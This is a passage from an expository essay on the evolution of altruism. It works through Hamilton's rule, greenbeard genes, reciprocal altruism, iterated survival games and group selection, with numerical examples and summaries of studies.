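*rkq* stays at zero however many strangers the rescuer saves. But the gene declines very slowly if few carriers ever face the danger, as with the villagers by the flooded river.

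Age changes the results too. If a man who can expect only one more child dies to save one brother who can expect three, the gene gains 1.5 copies for every one it loses.

Rescuers don't have to do this arithmetic. A gene that makes people jump in after anyone who is drowning, at a 10% risk of dying themselves, spreads if the average relatedness of the drowning people to the rescuer is above 0.1. This happens, for example, if more than a fifth of them are the rescuer's siblings and the rest are strangers.

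### Assortment without kinship

Nothing in the derivation requires partners to belong to the same family. The covariance of *p* and *p*′ can be positive for any reason that brings altruists together. In terms of interaction probabilities, altruists do better than selfish individuals if

*b* × (chance that an altruist receives help − chance that a selfish individual does) > *c*

Skyrms points out in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* that this way of calculating expected fitness has the same form as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the probability of each outcome is conditional on the act.

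Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, apply the idea to a group of *N* members. Each cooperator pays *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally. Let *e*C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's partners, and *e*D the number among a non-cooperator's partners. Cooperators increase if

*e*C − *e*D > *cN*/*b* − 1

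In a group of five with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a cooperator gives up 1 and gets back 0.6. To do as well as a non-cooperator, the average number of cooperators among its four partners (*e*C) must exceed the average among a non-cooperator's partners (*e*D) by at least 2/3. When groups form at random, *e*C and *e*D are equal, so cooperators decline.

Fletcher and Doebeli then devised a case in which altruism spreads although altruists never help carriers of the same gene. Some bacteria carry gene A for helping, others carry a different helping gene, B, and the rest carry neither. An experimenter always pairs A-carriers with B-carriers, and non-helpers with one another. Both helping genes spread. They can also spread if helping kills the helper but, as with *Salmonella*, each carrier helps only with probability *q*. A carrier receives the benefit *b* only if it survives and its partner dies, so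 its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*qb*. This is highest, at *b*/4, when half the carriers die, and the genes then spread if *b* is more than four times the payoff of the non-helpers.

Kay, Keller and Lehmann reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2020. *How does altruism evolve?* (2020), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that they examined 89 theoretical models in which altruism evolved. The modellers credited relatedness in 46 of them. In the other 43, the modellers credited another mechanism, such as the structure of a social network, but the altruists in all of those models were in fact helping relatives. The blog's author, the biologist Jerry Coyne, concludes that altruism cannot evolve without kin selection, which is selection through effects on relatives.

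That is too strong as a statement of logic, because the example with two genes works. But Fletcher and Doebeli themselves call it very artificial, and it needs an experimenter to do the pairing. Kinship is the most common way for assortment to arise without one. (Fletcher and Doebeli also count reciprocity as assortment: an animal that helps only those who have helped it brings helpers and help together.)

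Kinship does not explain why people risk their lives for strangers. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, observe that genetic assortment in human populations is not unusual for animals. People are relatively good at recognising kin, and culture gives them ways of assorting that other species may lack, but their morality extends to people who are not related to them at all. Coyne, too, suspects that culture plays a part in the behaviour of volunteer firefighters and of soldiers who throw themselves on grenades.

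### Greenbeard genes and their cheats

Altruists could recognise one another most directly by a visible mark. A "greenbeard" is a gene, or a group of genes inherited together, that gives its carriers such a mark, for example a green beard, and makes them help anyone else who has it. If only carriers have the mark, all the help goes to carriers. Relatedness at that gene is then 1, even between carriers with no recent common ancestor, and selection would favour dying to save two others. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the regression form of Hamilton's rule covers greenbeards as well as families.

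A mutant can exploit this arrangement by growing the beard without helping anyone. Suppose that individuals meet at random, with *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1 as before, and that half the population are bearded helpers. One in a hundred is a cheat, who has a beard but never helps, and the rest have no beard. Helpers have a 59.9% chance of survival, individuals without beards 50%, and cheats 65%. The cheats therefore increase at the expense of the helpers. Once helpers make up less than a third of bearded individuals, they are less likely to survive than individuals without beards. Eventually the helpers disappear, some of the population still have beards, and everyone again has a 50% chance of survival.

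Greenbeard altruism lasts only as long as the beard is a reliable sign that its bearer helps. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* finds that it can persist among unrelated individuals who meet at random if the genetic correlation between the beard and helping stays above a threshold. That threshold depends on how strongly the beard affects helping and on the strength of selection. It is less clear what would keep the correlation that high, since every individual that has the beard but doesn't help lowers it.

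Family resemblance is harder to fake because it extends across the whole genome. If a mutation anywhere in a woman's genome stops her from helping her siblings, each of them has a 50% chance of carrying it too, so she also tends to receive less help. *The evolution of mutualism with modifiers* found a similar contrast in a model of two species that help each other. Selection always favoured suppressing the help when assortment depended on a single gene in each species, but helping could persist when assortment extended across the genome, as long as it exceeded *c*/*b*.

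### When relatives compete with each other

If offspring settle near their parents, neighbours will be relatives, and even indiscriminate help will mostly reach kin. Hamilton saw this as a promising way for altruism to evolve. However, neighbours also compete for the same food, land and nesting sites, so in a crowded area, saving one cousin may only cause another to starve.

A simple correction to Hamilton's rule shows how much this matters. Each act of help adds *b* − *c* lives on balance. If the number of places is fixed, the same number of other individuals must lose theirs. Let *s* be the share of these who are local, and *R* their relatedness to the helper. Selection favours helping if

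*rb* − *c* > *sR*(*b* − *c*)

Suppose that *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, and that the helper is as closely related to its competitors as to those it helps, so *R* is also 0.5. If all the competition is with distant strangers, helpers are ahead by 0.05. If half of it is local, the advantage is zero. If all of it is local, helpers are behind by 0.05, and increasing *b* doesn't change this, because the benefit cancels out just as it did in the well-mixed population. Peter Taylor published a model with this kind of cancellation in 1992, and David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin published another that year.

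Helpers can benefit despite local competition if they favour close kin over other neighbours. If they help siblings but compete with neighbours whose relatedness to them is only 0.1, they are ahead by 0.03 even when all competition is local.

Competition between relatives can also favour a different kind of self-sacrifice. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes an animal that leaves its birthplace, risking death but freeing a place for its relatives. If all the others stay, selection favours leaving when *r* exceeds the chance of dying on the way.

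*Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* argues that selfish individuals also compete with one another, which reduces what they gain from selfishness. In its models, this easily offsets the harm that competition does to altruists, and altruism can persist even when altruists are only slightly more likely than selfish individuals to interact with altruists.

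### Tests with robots and birds

Researchers can rarely measure *r*, *b* and *c* together in nature, so Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set all three in a simulation. Groups of eight small robots pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item, worth *c*, or give it up so that the other seven shared a benefit of *b*. Each robot's 33 genes determined how it moved and whether it shared. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by varying the proportion of clones in the groups. They let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit.

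Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the populations shared about half their food on average but varied widely, as expected from drift alone. Hamilton's rule held even though many mutations had large effects, which made selection stronger than its derivations commonly assume. But Waibel and colleagues built the robots' world so that costs and benefits added up, and much of the dispute about the rule concerns cases where they do not.

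In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) studied a wild population near Sheffield that they and their colleagues had followed since 1994. All long-tailed tits try to breed, but predators destroy most nests. Birds that fail late in the season often help feed another pair's chicks. They prefer to help relatives, whom they recognise by calls learned when young, but many end up helping unrelated birds, so the average relatedness of helpers to the chicks was only 0.16.

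Each helper added about 0.29 sons that survived to breed (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.53). Multiplying by 0.16 gives a benefit of 0.047. A male's average relatedness to his own brood is 0.48, so he would break even if helping left him with about 0.1 fewer surviving sons of his own. That is a large loss when the average pair produces only 0.26 such sons a year. Helping did lower the helpers' survival, but Hatchwell and colleagues found that the benefits outweighed this. Competition with the helped chicks was probably negligible, because the birds hold no territories and crowding barely affects their survival.

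Hatchwell and colleagues cite a review that found only 12 studies of natural populations with enough data for an explicit test of this kind, and only one of those was on a cooperatively breeding bird. Some theorists doubt that these 12 studies tested anything.

### The dispute over the rule's generality

The dispute became heated after *Nature* published Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's *Evolution of eusociality* (2010). Part of their case concerned ants, bees and wasps. A female in these groups is more closely related to her full sisters (*r* = 3/4) than to her own daughters (*r* = 1/2), and biologists had used this to explain why sterile workers evolved so often in these insects. Nowak and his co-authors pointed out that termites had never fitted the explanation, and that by the 1990s biologists had found other exceptions, including a beetle. This counts against that explanation, but Hamilton's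 rule does not depend on the asymmetry. Helping siblings at *r* = 1/2 can spread if the benefit is large enough.

Their more general charge was that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". More than 130 biologists replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness, the accounting system behind the rule, is as general as the theory of natural selection itself. (An individual's inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring it owes to its neighbours' help, and adds the offspring its own help gives to others, weighted by relatedness.)

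Both statements can be true, because the two sides define *b* and *c* differently. One side compares what happened with what would have happened if the altruist had not helped. The other fits a straight-line regression to everyone's fitness and calls the slopes *b* and −*c*. The two definitions give the same values if costs and benefits simply add up, but not if, for instance, two altruists together achieve more than the sum of their separate efforts.

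Suppose that helping costs 0.12 and gives the partner 0.1, that two altruists who meet each gain an extra 0.1, and that *r* is 0.5. Without the extra gain, *rb* is only 0.05, so altruists ought to decline. In fact they decline only when they make up less than 40% of the population, and increase above that. The regression slopes change with the altruists' share:

| Altruists' share | Fitted *b* | Fitted *c* | *rb* − *c* |
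|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.080 | −0.010 |
| 40% | 0.147 | 0.073 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.153 | 0.067 | +0.010 |

The last column always has the right sign. But the fitted cost never equals the actual cost of helping, 0.12, and the figures in one row do not predict those in the next.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, builds a solution from this observation. He shows that a version of the Price equation holds for every regression model of fitness that includes at least a constant and a straight-line effect of the individual's own gene. Each version produces its own rule for when a gene spreads. If the gene affects only its carrier, the rule is simply 0 > *c*. Adding an effect on the partner gives Hamilton's rule. Adding a bonus *d* for pairs of altruists gives a rule that David Queller proposed in 1985:

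*rb* + *r*₂*d* > *c*

Here *r*₂, the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, equals *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, where *x* is the altruists' share of the population. In the example, the left side is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05*x*, which exceeds 0.12 when *x* is above 40%. Only *r*₂ now changes with *x*, while *b*, *c* and *d* stay the same.

Van Veelen agrees with the defenders that Hamilton's rule, with fitted slopes, always gets the direction of selection right. But he adds that every other rule in the family does too, including 0 > *c* if *c* is itself a fitted slope, so this is no reason to prefer Hamilton's version. He recommends the rule whose model matches how fitness actually depends on the two partners' genes. In reply to his reviewers, he also argued that the 12 field studies rest on a mistake, because no data could have refuted a rule with fitted slopes. His earlier *Can Hamilton's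 rule be violated?* makes a similar argument. His criticism is fair as applied to the word "test", but the tit study's result could still have been different. If helpers had made no difference to the chicks' survival, helping relatives would have been a poor explanation for the birds' behaviour.

*The science of sacrifice* (2025), the University of Amsterdam's press release for van Veelen's paper, presents the paper as resolving one of the biggest theoretical disputes in evolutionary biology. The paper's reviewers were more measured. One welcomed a version of Hamilton's rule from one of its harshest critics, but doubted that field biologists could estimate the additional terms. Another noted that adding terms was not a new idea, but found a systematic treatment useful. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) thinks van Veelen's method adds realism but points out that, like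 the older regression, it does not predict the outcome of selection, because the researcher has to know how the gene's frequency changed before fitting the model.

Defenders of inclusive fitness have also made concessions. Wild and West accept that fitted costs and benefits may depend on how the average individual behaves. They list several ways of handling combined effects, including Queller's extra term and the assumption that selection is weak. Where effects do not simply add together, they call inclusive fitness an "incredibly useful, perhaps indispensable, approximation", which is a weaker claim than complete generality.

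Wild and West were replying to a different challenge, from Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues, who want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure they call folk inclusive fitness. This measure counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to others' help, plus the help it gives to relatives. Wild and West object that this counts the same offspring twice. With double counting, we would expect a gene that makes full siblings help one another to spread when *b* > *c*, but the correct condition is *b*/2 > *c*. Dying for two brothers would be a clear gain rather than breaking even. Fromhage and Jennions propose a correction, which Wild and West reject.

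These disputes do not change the rescue table, as long as the value of each life saved doesn't depend on who else is an altruist. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* confirms that in a donation game between siblings, a population of cooperators is stable whenever Hamilton's rule holds, however the genes produce the behaviour. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas between siblings, selection may lead to a population of defectors or a stable mixture, or the outcome may depend on how common cooperators were at the start.

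Queller's extra term also matters among unrelated people. If *r* is zero, *r*₂ is the altruists' share of the population, *x*, and helping spreads when *xd* > *c*. With a cost of 0.12 and a bonus of 0.3, it would spread among strangers once more than 40% of them were helpers. But a helper who meets another helper then gains more from the bonus than the help costs, so the helping is mutual benefit rather than altruism.

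## When the survivor needs the helper alive

Helping an unrelated person can also benefit the helper if the person saved is later in a position to save the helper. The biologist Robert Trivers explained how in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), with another example of a drowning man. If nobody jumps in, the man has a one-in-two chance of dying. A rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning. Trivers assumed that if someone attempts a rescue, either both reach the bank or both drown.

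If the two men never meet again, the rescuer takes a 5% risk of dying and gains nothing. But suppose each will fall in once, with only the other nearby. Without rescues, each has a 50% chance of dying. If they rescue each other, each runs a 5% risk twice, once as the drowning man and once as the rescuer, for a total risk of just under 10%.

Trivers called such exchanges reciprocal altruism, although under the rules of counting in the first section they are mutual benefit.

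### Cheats, grudges and the dead

A man who has been rescued from drowning may be tempted to stay on the bank when his rescuer falls in, because jumping in carries a 5% risk of death. But if the rescuer later refuses to help him in return, his own risk of dying the next time he falls in rises from 5% to 50%. Jumping in is therefore safer if his chance of falling in again is more than about 11%. Selection can work against cheats, but only if they are likely enough to need the same people again.

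Some birds seem to make their help in dangerous situations conditional in this way. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, which attack owls that come near their nests. When an owl was near neighbours that had helped them before, 30 of 32 pairs joined the attack. No pair went to the aid of neighbours that had not helped.

Reciprocity can support only a limited amount of risk, because a rescuer who dies cannot be repaid. Even a man who was certain to fall in later would do better to stay on the bank if a rescuer's chance of drowning were above 29%. At 29%, two successive risks combine to give the 50% chance of death that he would face without help. No promise of future help could make up for certain death. Survivors could look after a dead rescuer's children, but only if he already had some.

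A man who stays on the bank puts himself at risk even if his partner never holds a grudge, because half the time the partner drowns and can't rescue him later. If the partner always jumps in, whatever has happened before, saving him is still the better choice when the chance of needing him again is more than about 22%. This reasoning requires no memory, gratitude or ability to recognise cheats, so it could also apply to animals that help unconditionally.

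### Two travellers and a series of dangerous nights

In 1902 the Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin argued that mutual aid was one of the main factors in evolution. He had been impressed by animals in northern Eurasia that survived winters and migrations together, where a lone animal had little chance. Wakeley and Nowak point out in *A two-player iterated survival game* (2019) that he overlooked the temptation to benefit at a companion's expense, which their model includes.

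Two individuals face the same danger *n* times in a row, for instance *n* freezing nights. Each is either a cooperator or a defector and behaves the same way every night, whatever the other does. If one dies, the other has to get through the remaining nights alone. Fitness is the chance of being alive at the end. In one of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, the chances of surviving a single night are as follows (the letters *b*, *c* and *d* no longer stand for benefits, costs and risks):

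| | With a cooperator | With a defector | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | *a* = 97% | *b* = 94% | 90% |
| Defector | *c* = 99% | *d* = 95% | 90% |

A single night is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting raises an individual's chance of survival by two percentage points if its partner cooperates and one if its partner defects.

For longer journeys, we can work forwards from the first night. A cooperator with a cooperative partner survives that night with probability *a*. The partner also survives with probability *a*, in which case the pair has *n* − 1 nights left. Otherwise the cooperator faces those nights alone. So

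*a*(*n*) = *a* × [*a* × *a*(*n* − 1) + (1 − *a*) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹]

where *a*(0) = 1. For two nights this gives 0.97 × (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.9), or 93.9%. The other pairings follow the same pattern:

*b*(*n*) = *b* × [*c* × *b*(*n* − 1) + (1 − *c*) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹]

*c*(*n*) = *c* × [*b* × *c*(*n* − 1) + (1 − *b*) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹]

*d*(*n*) = *d* × [*d* × *d*(*n* − 1) + (1 − *d*) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹]

These formulas assume that the partners' deaths on any one night are independent of each other.

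If partners meet at random, the replicator equation makes the outcome depend on two comparisons. One is between *a*(*n*) and *c*(*n*), the chances of cooperators and defectors whose partners cooperate. The other is between *b*(*n*) and *d*(*n*), their chances when their partners defect. There are four possible types of game:

| Better against a cooperator | Better against a defector | Type of game | Effect of selection |
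|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting | Defecting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Removes cooperators |
| Cooperating | Defecting | Stag Hunt | Removes cooperators if they start below a threshold, and defectors otherwise |
| Defecting | Cooperating | Hawk–Dove | Maintains a mixture |
| Cooperating | Cooperating | Harmony Game | Removes defectors |

The Hawk–Dove game is named after contests over food. A dove retreats from a hawk, which takes all the food, but two hawks injure each other, so each type does well when it is rare.

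### How many nights cooperation needs

Applying the formulas to journeys of different lengths gives these chances of survival:

| Nights | Cooperator with cooperator | Defector with cooperator | Cooperator with defector | Defector with defector | Cooperators' eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 38.12% | 38.08% | 0.5% |
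| 20 | 42.0% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% | 23% |
| 30 | 24.5% | 25.8% | 13.8% | 11.6% | 64% |
| 38 | 15.61% | 15.58% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 100% |
| 60 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 100% |

As journeys get longer, cooperators at first do worse relative to defectors. When both have cooperative partners, the defector's lead over a cooperator grows from two points after one night to more than seven after ten. But on journeys of 15 nights or more, a rare cooperator does slightly better than the defectors around it, so cooperators can invade. On journeys of 38 nights or more, cooperators have the advantage however common they are, and selection removes the defectors.

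Cooperators do better, even though defecting is safer on every night that both partners are alive, because a defector's partner dies sooner. A cooperator has a 6% chance of dying each night if it travels with a defector, compared with 3% if it travels with another cooperator. Once the partner is dead, the defector's own risk rises from 1% to 10% a night. This seldom matters on a short journey, but on a long one the defector will probably spend many nights alone.

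The chance that both partners survive a night is *a*², or 94.1%, for two cooperators. It is *bc*, or 93.1%, for a mixed pair and *d*², or 90.3%, for two defectors. These small differences compound. After 38 nights, both partners are still alive in 9.9% of cooperative pairs, 6.5% of mixed pairs and 2.0% of pairs of defectors. Wakeley and Nowak prove that if *a*² is larger than *bc*, *d*² and the chance of surviving a night alone, a long enough journey favours cooperators in a large population, whatever kind of game each night is. (At very low frequencies they may remain at a slight disadvantage.)

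For cooperators to be favoured at every frequency, the journey can have to be so long that few survive it. In the example, at least 84% of cooperators must die even in a population without defectors. This condition suits organisms that produce many offspring and lose most of them better than it suits people. Wakeley and Nowak suggest that their model may fit single-celled organisms best, because it assumes fixed behaviour and offspring that copy one parent.

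Selection can favour cooperators on a less deadly journey if being alone is more dangerous. With an 80% chance of surviving each night alone, cooperators can invade if the journey lasts at least five nights, and they are favoured at every frequency if it lasts at least 16. In a population of cooperators, about 45% survive a 16-night journey.

### When being alone is safe

The result reverses if lone survivors do well enough. If they have a 96% chance of surviving each night, defectors beat cooperators on journeys of any length. Losing a partner then harms a defector much less, and a defector whose partner also defects is safer alone.

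Repetition can even turn selection against cooperation that benefits the cooperator every night. In another of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, cooperating raises an individual's own chance of surviving each night by ten percentage points, whichever partner it has. But an individual in a pair has only a 40% to 80% chance of surviving the night, while a lone survivor has a 90% chance. Defectors lose their partners sooner, so they spend less time in the dangerous partnership. On long journeys, this makes up for the extra risk they run at the start.

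Population size also matters. If the whole population is one cooperator and one defector, the defector is always more likely to survive in examples like these. The partner's death removes the defector's only competitor, and losing a partner can't put it at a disadvantage to other defectors because there are none.

The outcome also depends on the assumption that partners die independently. Suppose the nightly chances in the first example stay the same but partners die together as often as those chances allow, perhaps because the same avalanche buries both. Two defectors would then both survive a night 95% of the time, and neither would ever be left alone. A cooperator among defectors would still have only a 94% chance of surviving each night, so cooperators could never invade. But a population of cooperators would still resist defectors on journeys of 15 nights or more. Eshel and Shaked's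 2001 survival game, which Wakeley and Nowak cite as a forerunner, avoids the assumption by letting the chance that both partners survive take any value.

### Repeated attacks and late betrayals

In 2009, József Garay applied a survival game to animals defending themselves against predators. In that model, as Wakeley and Nowak summarise it, each animal inherits a probability of helping its partner during an attack. In some cases, helpers could not invade a selfish population that faced a single attack but could invade one that faced eight. The predator kills more animals over eight attacks, but an animal that has let its partner die also has to face more attacks alone.

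Fixed types leave out the obvious strategy of keeping the partner alive early on and betraying it near the end. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, this temptation eliminates cooperation in every round. Both players should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Salagnac and Wakeley (2021) found in *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* that cooperation need not break down completely. A player whose partner always cooperates may do best by defecting only on a certain number of final nights, and that number does not depend on the length of the journey. With the nightly survival chances in the first example and a 90% chance for a lone survivor, the best number is 16, whether the journey lasts 20 nights or 2,000. If the lone survivor's chance is 80%,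 the best number is six.

A population of unconditional cooperators is therefore vulnerable to late defectors even when it can resist constant ones. On a long journey in the first example, defecting on the last 16 nights raises an individual's chance of survival by about a tenth. Partners may then begin to defect earlier as well, but once a partner is going to defect on the last 34 nights, defecting even earlier reduces an individual's chance of survival. Some cooperation can therefore remain at the beginning of a long journey.

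Kayser and Lampert (2021), in *Survivor's dilemma*, measured fitness by expected lifespan and extended the model to groups of three. They describe the death of a cheated partner as an indirect punishment, because it leaves the defector vulnerable. With two players, cooperation could spread only if enough of the population already cooperated, but with three, cooperators could invade a population of all defectors under some conditions.

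Kayser and Lampert also found that, with two players, fewer cooperators were needed at the start when the environment was less volatile. This is compatible with the idea that harsh conditions favour cooperation, because a partner is worth protecting only if the protector is likely to live long enough to benefit. Wakeley and Nowak's long journeys create more occasions on which a partner is useful, but there are no such occasions when a danger kills nearly everyone at once.

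### Paying a cost to stay alive

Smirnov (2025), in *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, models partners competing for food or other resources as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma of up to *t* rounds. Each earns *R* in a round if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *T* and the cooperator *S*. After every round, both face the same cost of survival, and an individual that earned too little is likely to die, which ends the partnership.

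Fitness here is the total amount an individual earns, including what it earned before it died. An animal that has eaten well may already have produced offspring, so its death does not cancel the benefit of its earlier meals.

Let *x* be the average number of rounds that two cooperators play together, and *z* the average number that a defector plays with a cooperator. In a population of cooperators, each earns *Rx*, while a single defector earns *Tz*. Cooperation is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy if *Rx* > *Tz*, or

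*x*/*z* > *T*/*R*

With *T* = 5 and *R* = 3, cooperative partnerships must last more than 1.67 times as long as exploitative ones. Suppose that two cooperators always survive, as does a defector with a cooperative partner. The number of rounds needed then depends on how likely the exploited cooperator is to survive each round:

| Exploited cooperator's chance of surviving a round | Rounds needed for cooperation to be stable |
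|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 100% | Never stable |

Cooperation is most secure when exploitation kills its victims quickly. If victims die after one round, a defector earns 5 once, while a cooperator earns 6 from two rounds of mutual cooperation. If victims always survive, the defector earns 5 in every round. Cooperation also loses this advantage if two cooperators playing together die after the first round, because both kinds of partnership then last one round and the defector earns 5 to the cooperator's 3.

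The rule *x*/*z* > *T*/*R* shows when a population of cooperators can keep defectors out, but not how cooperators became common. Suppose that *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, and that everyone with a defecting partner dies after one round. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing while the defectors earn 1 each, so it cannot invade, however many rounds were possible. The same is true whenever exploited cooperators die after one round, because a rare cooperator earns *S* once, each defector earns *P* at least once, and *P* is larger than *S* by definition.

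If cooperators make up a share *p* of the population and partnerships last *t* rounds, cooperators earn 3*tp* on average and defectors earn 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperators earn more when *p* exceeds 1/(3*t* − 4). This threshold falls as partnerships get longer, from half the population with two rounds to an eighth with four and about 4% with ten, but it never reaches zero.

Smirnov's simulation started above such a threshold. 30% of its 1,000 individuals were cooperators, and each pair played up to four rounds with *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 1. Defectors took over when staying alive used up 1 unit a round, and cooperators soon predominated when it used up 2. This is good evidence that making survival harder can help an established minority of cooperators. A few isolated cooperators would still need something else to bring them together, such as chance in a small population or living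 near their relatives.

### When the cheat can find another partner

A dead partner is a serious loss only if it is hard to replace. In Wakeley and Nowak's first example, suppose that anyone whose partner dies finds a new one before the next night. In a population of cooperators, a single defector would always have a cooperative partner and a 99% chance of surviving each night, compared with 97% for everyone else. The defector's chance of surviving 38 nights would be 68%, and each cooperator's would be 31%. Cooperation would be unstable however long the journey.

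Even a small chance of replacing a dead partner can favour defection. Suppose an individual whose partner has died must spend at least one night alone, and has some chance of joining a new partner after each night alone. If this chance is more than about 3%, a single defector among cooperators has the advantage however long the journey lasts. The original result therefore applies to few cases beyond travellers who are almost completely cut off from others.

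Voluntary separation creates a similar problem. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can leave after any round and start again with a partner who doesn't know their history. A population in which everyone cooperates from the first round cannot be stable, because a mutant can defect, leave, and do the same to its next partner, earning the highest payoff every time.

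Nevertheless, the option to leave raised cooperation in Graser and colleagues' simulations by an average of 42% across the conditions they tested. Cooperators could leave defectors and stay with one another, which produced the kind of assortment discussed in the last section. One successful strategy was to defect in the first round with a new partner, cooperate from then on, and leave if the partner defected after the first round. The initial defection discourages cheats from moving from partner to partner, because they would face it again with each new one.

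These players respond to what their partners do, so their success does not show that the unconditional helpers in the survival games would survive. In both kinds of model, the outcome depends crucially on the value of life without the current partner. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb let players end a partnership and live alone, and find that this helps cooperation if the payoff for living alone is neither too high nor too low.

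Large groups weaken the incentive to rescue others even if nobody can move to another group. Suppose that a villager has ten neighbours who would all jump into the river for him, and that whenever he falls in, one of them, chosen at random, is nearby. Using Trivers's figures, he benefits from rescuing a particular neighbour only if he expects to fall in more than twice. With a hundred neighbours, he would have to expect more than 20 falls. Each neighbour is still as useful to the village, but the villager who risks his life to save one receives only a small part of that benefit.

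Smirnov's extension to larger groups has the same limitation. In it, cooperation is stable if one additional defector greatly reduces everyone else's chance of survival. This could be true of a small crew on a damaged boat, but it is unlikely in a city.

Reciprocity works better in large groups if people hear how others have behaved. If the whole village learns that a man stood by while his neighbour drowned, and nobody will rescue him afterwards, he loses the help of a hundred people rather than one. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. It requires villagers to have reliable information about who refused to help, and to be able to distinguish someone who refused from someone who couldn't swim.

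### Why the red-pressers never need the blue-pressers

The button game has no later stage in which a red-presser's survival depends on having a blue-presser alive. Adding such a stage would not save the blue-pressers. Suppose that a failed vote leads to famine and war, as some blue-pressers predict, and that this halves the survivors' expected number of children. Red's fitness then falls from one to one half, but blue's is still zero. In Wakeley and Nowak's game, a defector whose partner has died bears the loss, while pairs of cooperators avoid it. A failed button vote harms all red-pressers equally and leaves no blue-pressers alive to benefit.

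Nor could a person do much to prevent the disaster by voting blue, because a single vote among billions almost never decides the outcome. Voting in small bands could make a difference. Suppose that the population divides at random into bands of three, each of which holds its own vote, and that losing one companion reduces the other two members' fitness by a fraction *h*. If exactly one of a person's two companions presses blue, pressing blue as well saves that companion and protects the person's own fitness. If both companions press red, pressing blue is fatal. With a share *x* of blue-pressers in the population, blue's advantage over red is

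2*x*(1 − *x*)*h* − (1 − *x*)²

Blue spreads once its share exceeds 1/(1 + 2*h*), where *h* is the fraction of their fitness that survivors lose when a companion dies. If they lose half, the threshold is 50%. If they lose a tenth, it is about 83%.

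## Competition between groups, and the case of war

Darwin thought that natural selection worked against self-sacrifice within a tribe but promoted it when tribes competed. In *Descent*, he wrote that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good "would be victorious over most other tribes ...". He reasoned that because tribes had always supplanted other tribes, the number of such people should rise over time.

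This argument drops the premise of a single, undivided population. It is arithmetically possible for altruists to become a smaller share of every tribe and still become a larger share of the species as a whole, although this can seem contradictory.

### How altruists can lose in every group and gain overall

In the first section's example, help raised the recipient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and lowered the helper's by 10. Suppose the same individuals live in two groups of 1,000 newborns and help only members of their own group.

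| | Altruists at birth | Altruists who survive | Selfish who survive | Altruists' share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 603 | 77 | 88.7% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 43 | 477 | 8.3% |
| Both groups | 50% | 646 | 554 | 53.8% |

The altruists' share falls in each group but rises from 50% to 53.8% overall, because the more altruistic group has 680 survivors and the other has 520. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

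The gain is temporary if the groups stay separate. If all survivors have the same number of children and nothing limits the size of either group, the altruists' overall share rises for seven generations, to 67%, as group 1 comes to make up most of the population. But selfish individuals are spreading inside group 1, so altruists fall below half again by generation 15 and eventually disappear.

If the groups merged into one well-mixed population, altruists would stop gaining at once. They can keep gaining only if groups repeatedly break up and re-form so that some have many more altruists than others.

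### Splitting selection into two parts

The Price equation can separate the competition between groups from the competition inside them. Let *V*B be the variance between groups in the share of altruists, and *V*W the average variance within groups. For the donation game in large groups,

average fitness × change in altruists' share = *V*B(*b* − *c*) − *V*W*c*

The first term is positive because a group gains *b* − *c* from each altruist, and the second is negative because each altruist's chance of survival is *c* lower than that of its selfish neighbours. In the table, *V*B is 0.16 and *V*W is 0.09. When both terms are divided by the average survival rate of 0.6, competition between groups adds 5.3 percentage points to the altruists' share and competition within groups subtracts 1.5.

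Rearranging the equation gives the condition for altruists to increase:

*c*/*b* < *V*B/(*V*B + *V*W)

Geneticists call the right-hand side *F*ST, the share of a population's genetic variation that lies between groups. It is zero if all groups have the same mixture and one if each group contains only one type. In the table it is 0.64, well above the cost-benefit ratio of one third. If the groups had started with 70% and 30% altruists, *F*ST would have been only 0.16, and the altruists' overall share would have fallen to 47.8%.

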